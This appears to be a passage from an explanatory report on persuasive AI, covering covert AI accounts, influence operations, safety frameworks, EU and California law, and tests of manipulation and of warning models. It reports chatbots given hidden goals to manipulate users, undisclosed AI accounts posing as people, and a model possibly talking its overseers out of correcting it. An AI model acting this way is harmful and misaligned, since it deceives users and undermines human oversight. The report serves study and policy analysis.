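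The researchers could still have asked a forum's members to opt in to a period when some replies might come from AI, without identifying which. Software could then have randomly assigned each post to an AI or a skilled human volunteer, with a full explanation afterwards. The r/ChangeMyView moderators wrote that they would have refused the actual study, so this design might have required a different forum. Forewarned people would probably be warier, but random assignment would have allowed a causal test of whether AI argues better than people do, which the secret experiment didn't provide. Secrecy was necessary mainly for learning whether unsuspecting people notice bots.

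### Influence operations that used ChatGPT

Propagandists and scammers also use undisclosed AI, and much of the public evidence comes from the companies whose models they use. OpenAI bans accounts that it links to covert influence operations, in which people hide who they are while trying to sway opinion or politics. It grades each operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category 1 is activity on one platform that doesn't spread. In category 4, mainstream media pick up the material; in category 5, prominent people amplify it; and in category 6, it leads to a policy response or a call for violence.

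| Operation | Category | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Five operations, May 2024 | 2 at most | Little engagement |
| Stop News, October 2024 | 3 | Apparent partnerships with other organisations |
| Tech and Tariffs | 1 | Posts on one platform |
| Trolling Stone, February 2026 | Low 4 | Articles on Argentinian news sites |
| No Bell, February 2026 | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| Dark Clark, October 2026 | 5 | Operatives reported that news outlets had picked up false stories |

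The 2024 ratings come from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) and a follow-up by OpenAI (2025). The Tech and Tariffs rating comes from a later OpenAI case report. Three of these ten operations reached category 4 or higher, but the scale measures how far material spreads, not how many people see or believe it. Stop News videos had about 255,000 views on YouTube. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but the operation ranks higher than Stop News because regional news sites ran some of its articles.

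OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes both February operations, Trolling Stone and No Bell. Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Most of its comments appeared under its own articles. Others appeared under Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music, where one reader replied in confusion. No Bell praised Russia's role in Africa, largely through articles credited to "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposedly Norwegian-trained academic who apparently doesn't exist. It placed these articles on real news sites, but its largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers.

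In another Russian operation, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks this was because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular than others. So influence operations, like campaigns that text voters openly, can use a model to write messages but still need another way to reach an audience.

Dark Clark is the first category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. But the operation's reach is weak evidence of AI's persuasiveness, because the operatives mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, whom they had reason to impress. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it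 disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who seem not to have known whom they worked for.

These operations mostly published posts and articles, so we can't learn much about them from the experiments on conversation. Scammers do hold conversations. In one scheme that OpenAI disrupted, scammers reached Indonesian men by buying advertisements for a fake dating agency, which led the men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers then took over with ChatGPT's help and pressed them for larger and larger payments. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

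### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI could remove many of the limits on such operations. *Science* published the paper in 2026. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these agents across several platforms.

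The danger they stress most is fake consensus. People reasonably give weight to what many others think, but only because those others have judged for themselves. If n people's errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average opinion is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten. A thousand accounts under one operator are worth one at most, but a reader who takes them for strangers will count a thousand. No single account has to be very persuasive for this to work.

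The Zurich experiment shows that parts of a swarm are feasible, since its accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's reputation score. But the accounts weren't a swarm, because researchers checked each comment and the accounts hardly ever appeared together. The 1,532 comments in the archive were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts couldn't fake a majority.

Earlier influence operations give reason to doubt how effective undisclosed AI accounts would be. When Russia's Internet Research Agency targeted American Twitter users in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result but attribute part of the weakness to the cost and slowness of human operators. AI would fix those problems, but it wouldn't necessarily get the material to people who didn't already agree with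 it. Accounts that like and share each other's posts might, however, push it into more feeds.

As of October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, concludes that the components of AI swarms are emerging but that nobody has shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. The operations in OpenAI's reports look like human-led campaigns that use AI tools. The warning is therefore a plausible forecast, and the strongest evidence for it concerns the technology's capabilities rather than its actual use.

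### Operations that nobody detects

OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI learned of this only through that request. The reports also described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers.

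Detected operations are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose there are 80 clumsy operations and 20 skilled ones, and investigators catch half of the clumsy ones but only a tenth of the skilled ones. They will catch 40 clumsy operations and two skilled ones, so skilled operations will make up about 5% of the published cases but 20% of the real total. We should therefore expect the published cases to be mostly failures, even if some operations succeed. Laws that require bots to identify themselves won't do much to correct this, because people running covert operations don't intend to comply.

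The bias may be smaller for operations with a very large audience, since more users, journalists and platform staff could notice them. The reports are therefore better evidence that no AI-run campaign has openly dominated a national debate than that small, gradual campaigns within particular communities have failed. The Zurich accounts were one of these smaller campaigns, and the forum's moderators learned about them from the researchers.

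## How developers and lawmakers limit persuasive AI

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its 2023 document on testing models for severe dangers, listed persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models acting on their own. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in every category and would not release one that still rated above medium with safeguards in place. It dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

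### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but didn't explain which ones it fails. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

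Persuasion seems to pass some of the tests. Experiments can measure it, and the framework counts a large drop in cost as new. A model can do for pence what a canvasser charges about £33 to do. Persuasion fails most clearly on severity, because a campaign that swung an election with false claims might kill nobody and destroy nothing, however bad people thought the result was. The last criterion is harder to apply, because opinions mostly drift back within months, but an election result stands even if voters change their minds again.

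OpenAI's decision follows fairly directly from measuring harm in deaths and dollars. The main dispute is whether a safety framework should also count political harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion wasn't even a "research category", the framework's label for risks that need more study before OpenAI can track them. The objection is a good one because OpenAI could have kept studying persuasion in that category without claiming that it met all five criteria. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

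OpenAI now addresses persuasion through rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The investigations have produced the reports on influence operations, among other results. But a ban on campaigning doesn't measure how persuasive a model is, and OpenAI gave up a persuasion rating that could have stopped a release.

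Persuasion returned to OpenAI's published frameworks in May 2026, when the company released a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation among four main risks, with election interference as an example. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks and for biological and similar weapons, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

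OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better for persuasion than testing before it. That makes sense for influence operations, because the same paragraph about tariffs could appear in a student's essay or a fake account's post, and only the pattern of use shows which it is. It makes less sense for persuasive conversations, because developers could measure how far a model moves people's opinions before releasing it, as researchers have repeatedly done.

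### Google DeepMind's threshold and the studies behind it

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. The current version (Google DeepMind, 2026) requires a written argument that a model at this level is safe before its public release. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and gives no numerical value for it.

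King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind's tests come from nine studies by its own researchers. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India, and gave each a decision about public policy, investment or health. About a third read one-sided information cards. The rest talked for at least five rounds to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. For half of this group, the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear. For the other half, it had instructions not to deceive people or make things up.

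Participants could then act on their views. In the investment studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the policy studies, they could agree to sign a petition or give part of a bonus to a civic group. In the health studies, they could spend part of a bonus on a trial of a food supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the funds, groups and supplements were fictitious.

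| Subject | Effect of the AI conversations compared with the cards |
|---|---|
| Investment | More people strengthened or reversed their view, and more staked their bonus |
| Public policy | More people strengthened or reversed their view, and more agreed to sign a petition, but donations didn't clearly change |
| Health | The model told to manipulate reversed more views; the other model strengthened fewer views than the cards did |

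In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the model was instructed to use such techniques, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the model usually changed minds about equally often with and without those instructions. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations that maligned some group. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt because people were already resisting its arguments.

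A developer that only counted manipulative phrases would therefore learn little about whether its model can change minds. It also couldn't rely on tests from one country, since Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Google reported in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model had reached none of the framework's critical levels. But deciding from these studies whether a model could cause severe harm takes a lot of judgement. Researchers can't ethically persuade people to give up their savings, so they measure whether people will stake a dollar. The framework doesn't explain how many such decisions would amount to severe harm.

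### Anthropic's rules for Claude and its customers

Anthropic's counterpart to these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, focuses on dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research, and has no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic addresses persuasion mostly through its rules for Claude, including the one against false impressions, and its usage policy for customers. In September 2025, the company relaxed a broad ban on campaign and lobbying material, so customers may now produce ordinary political content but may not deceive voters or target them for a campaign. Anthropic's system cards for new models have included tests of political even-handedness, which can detect a slant but don't measure how persuasive a model is.

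OpenAI's written usage rules are stricter than Anthropic's because they restrict campaigning itself. Neither company's rules depend on how persuasive the model is, so a more persuasive model would be subject to the same rules. Developers also worry about a model influencing the people who oversee it, because a model that could talk those people out of correcting it would weaken the developers' other safeguards.

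### Article 5 and a chatbot that gets its facts wrong

The EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans some manipulative systems outright. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the main clause of Article 5, a system is illegal only if all of the following are true:

1. It uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
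2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

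If a political party ran a chatbot with the most persuasive settings from the 77,000-person experiment, it would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, seven of them inaccurate. If the party had told the chatbot to invent evidence, the technique would plainly be deceptive. But the party might have asked only for plenty of facts, which lowered accuracy in that experiment without any instruction to lie. The party could then argue that the errors were accidents, though this defence would weaken if it knew the error rate and left the chatbot running.

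False facts can impair an informed decision. But the law is about behaviour, and most experiments on political persuasion measure opinions. In the 2024 US election experiment, each chatbot moved preferences by only about 1.4 points on average. A regulator would struggle to show that any particular voter had switched, though a randomised experiment could show an effect across a group.

Significant harm is the hardest part to prove. The Act's preamble refers mainly to physical and psychological health and financial interests. Someone who votes differently because of a wrong statistic about rents has not obviously been harmed in any of these ways. A lawyer could argue that the electorate is a group and that a distorted election harms it, but it is unclear whether a court would agree. The case would be much stronger against a chatbot that told a rival party's supporters the wrong polling date,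 because they would lose their chance to vote.

A one-sided chatbot that gets many facts wrong is therefore probably legal under Article 5, even though a campaign could easily end up with one just by trying to make its chatbot persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately defined harm more broadly. They count manipulative techniques as harmful in themselves, because a developer can look for these before release, when nobody has been affected yet.

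The Act's high-risk category fits the party's chatbot better, because it includes systems intended to influence how people vote. It brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

### The EU code of practice

The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused.

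The code requires its signatories to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which is why that risk reappeared in OpenAI's documents a year after the company had dropped it. The code covers strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs that targets large populations or important decision-makers. It therefore fits mass political persuasion better than Article 5, which applies only if significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely.

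But the code applies to the model's developer, not to whoever runs the chatbot, and it gives the developer a lot of freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework has only a short paragraph on manipulation instead of risk tiers, so signing the code evidently doesn't yet lead to a clear public limit. California's frontier AI law does even less about persuasion because it focuses on catastrophes, such as incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

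### Telling people that they are talking to a bot

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. California has had a narrower law since 2019, which bans passing a bot off as human to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote.

California's law would not cover several of the cases in earlier sections. It applies to websites and apps, so it may not cover a campaign's ordinary text messages. It defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or almost all automated, and the Zurich researchers, who checked each comment before posting it, could have argued that their accounts didn't qualify. They also weren't selling anything or trying to influence a vote.

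Both laws help against impersonation, but they do little to limit persuasion by a chatbot that people already know is an AI. In most experiments, an AI label hardly changed how much people's views shifted. In one experiment, showing people the chatbot's instructions roughly halved the shift, but neither law requires operators to publish those instructions.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
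| EU ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | In force since February 2025, with fines since August 2025 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
| EU duty to disclose chatbots (Article 50) | In force since August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk election systems | Not yet in force |
| California's bot disclosure law | In force since July 2019 |
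| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 |

### Comparing a model's influence with deliberation among citizens

A ban on all influence would also rule out a chatbot that explains a tax proposal well enough to change someone's mind. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a way to tell good influence from bad without first agreeing on the right answer to each political question. They compare a model's effect with that of a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts with competing views. Organisers survey participants before and after. If a model moves people in roughly the same direction as the poll, that is some evidence that its influence is healthy.

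The researchers used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans discuss one of 12 topics with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They did not tell the models to persuade. A quarter of the participants formed a control group and chatted about travel instead.

About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said their views had changed. The average shift on each proposal after the AI conversations was positively associated with its shift in the original polls, both for the general political questions (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no significant association, but it was only a third as large as the group that discussed the proposals, which weakens the comparison.

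The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models agreed with people too readily, though they didn't test this. Unlike chatbot users, people in a discussion group have to listen to someone from the other party.

The benchmark also measures only people's final opinions. If a deliberative poll made people more favourable to nuclear power, a chatbot that achieved the same shift with invented statistics would score well. The researchers acknowledge that a model might also score badly because it gave people better information than the poll did and moved them the other way. When a model's results differ from the poll's, that is therefore a reason to read the transcripts, especially if the model's developer stands to gain from the difference.

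The test would catch a model that pushes people hard towards one party on many issues, but it could easily miss a mild slant. With 4,088 people spread over six models and 12 topics, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. The researchers found no clear differences between the models' effects on beliefs, but they could have missed moderate ones with groups this small. The polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll on it.

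### A second model that warns the user

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model that reads a user's conversation with a manipulative chatbot and can privately warn the user after each message. This "warden" can't see the chatbot's instructions or block its replies.

The researchers had 120 people make decisions with the help of an AI in four situations:

- Choosing between two job candidates.
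- Deciding which files a coding assistant may open.
- Picking a business strategy to present to a board.
- Investing in one of three funds.

In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the high-fee fund. The other two were honest, which let the researchers count false alarms.

People made the choice that the manipulative AI steered them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, a large drop of 35 percentage points. Some people would have made that choice anyway, so the first figure overstates the AI's persuasive effect. The reduction was significant in every situation except hiring, where it was 19 points. The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator, which suggests that people could use weaker models to protect themselves from the most capable systems.

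The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advice. In conversations without a hidden goal, it lowered the share who made the sensible choice by 8.6 points. Suppose that losing a good decision is as bad as failing to prevent a bad one, and that a share q of conversations is manipulative. The warden then does more good than harm only if

35.0 × q > 8.6 × (1 − q)

which means q has to be above about 20%. In ordinary use of a reputable assistant, the true share is probably far lower. The calculation is a bit unfair to the warden, since some of its "false alarms" led people to share a single file instead of a whole folder, which is hardly a bad outcome. Still, it suggests turning a warden on for risky decisions or unfamiliar chatbots, or making it much less jumpy, before running it all day.

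A warden would be harder to use in political conversations. In the experiment, one fund was a worse choice, but voters disagree about what a good immigration policy is. A warden that interrupts can also influence the user, and people would need a reason to trust whoever built it.

### Overt, stealth and covert uses

The measures also differ in which kinds of persuasion they can address. In the table, "overt" and "stealth" persuasion mean the same as in the eight-week experiment, and "covert accounts" are accounts that hide that they are AI.

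| Measure | Overt persuasion | Stealth persuasion | Covert accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests with people | Can measure its strength | Miss it if an operator adds the instruction later | Don't cover posts and articles written for others to publish |
| Usage rules and monitoring | Can stop customers who break the rules | Can stop customers, but not the developer itself | Can catch users of the developer's own service |
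| Article 5 | Applies if deceptive and seriously harmful | Secrecy may help prove the technique, but small effects make harm hard to prove | Applies, if investigators can find the operator |
| Bot disclosure laws | Reveal the AI, not its aim | Make little difference, as users know it is AI | Ban many of them, but depend on detection |
| DeliberationBench | Can reveal a strong slant | Would need many more participants | Not designed for this |
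| Warden | Can warn during the conversation | Might notice a remark, but not one that keeps coming up over weeks | Would need access to what people read on social media |

The biggest gap in these limits is that a developer could secretly use its own assistant to persuade people. A company that wanted its assistant to favour a policy would write the instruction, run the monitoring and choose which tests to publish. The code of practice requires the company to assess the risk of manipulation, but outside auditors would have to find any slant it hid.

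### What a developer can't control after releasing a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close an account or change the model's instructions. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing the conversations. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards, including those trained into the model.

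The EU's rules for the largest models don't fill this gap. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes roughly

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

or about a fourteenth of the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Yet a Llama model of that size became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o with help from a model that picked its best replies. A threshold based on training computation is a poor way to find persuasive models, because so much of the persuasion comes from what people do with a model afterwards.

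Article 5 and the disclosure laws still apply to whoever uses an open model, because they regulate conduct as well as developers. Authorities can therefore act against a known party or company. They will have more trouble with an anonymous operator abroad, and the model's developer will have no records to give them.

Open models can also weaken the limits on closed ones. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have fewer safeguards, in which case releasing its own model adds little risk. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but if every developer reasons this way about persuasion, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.
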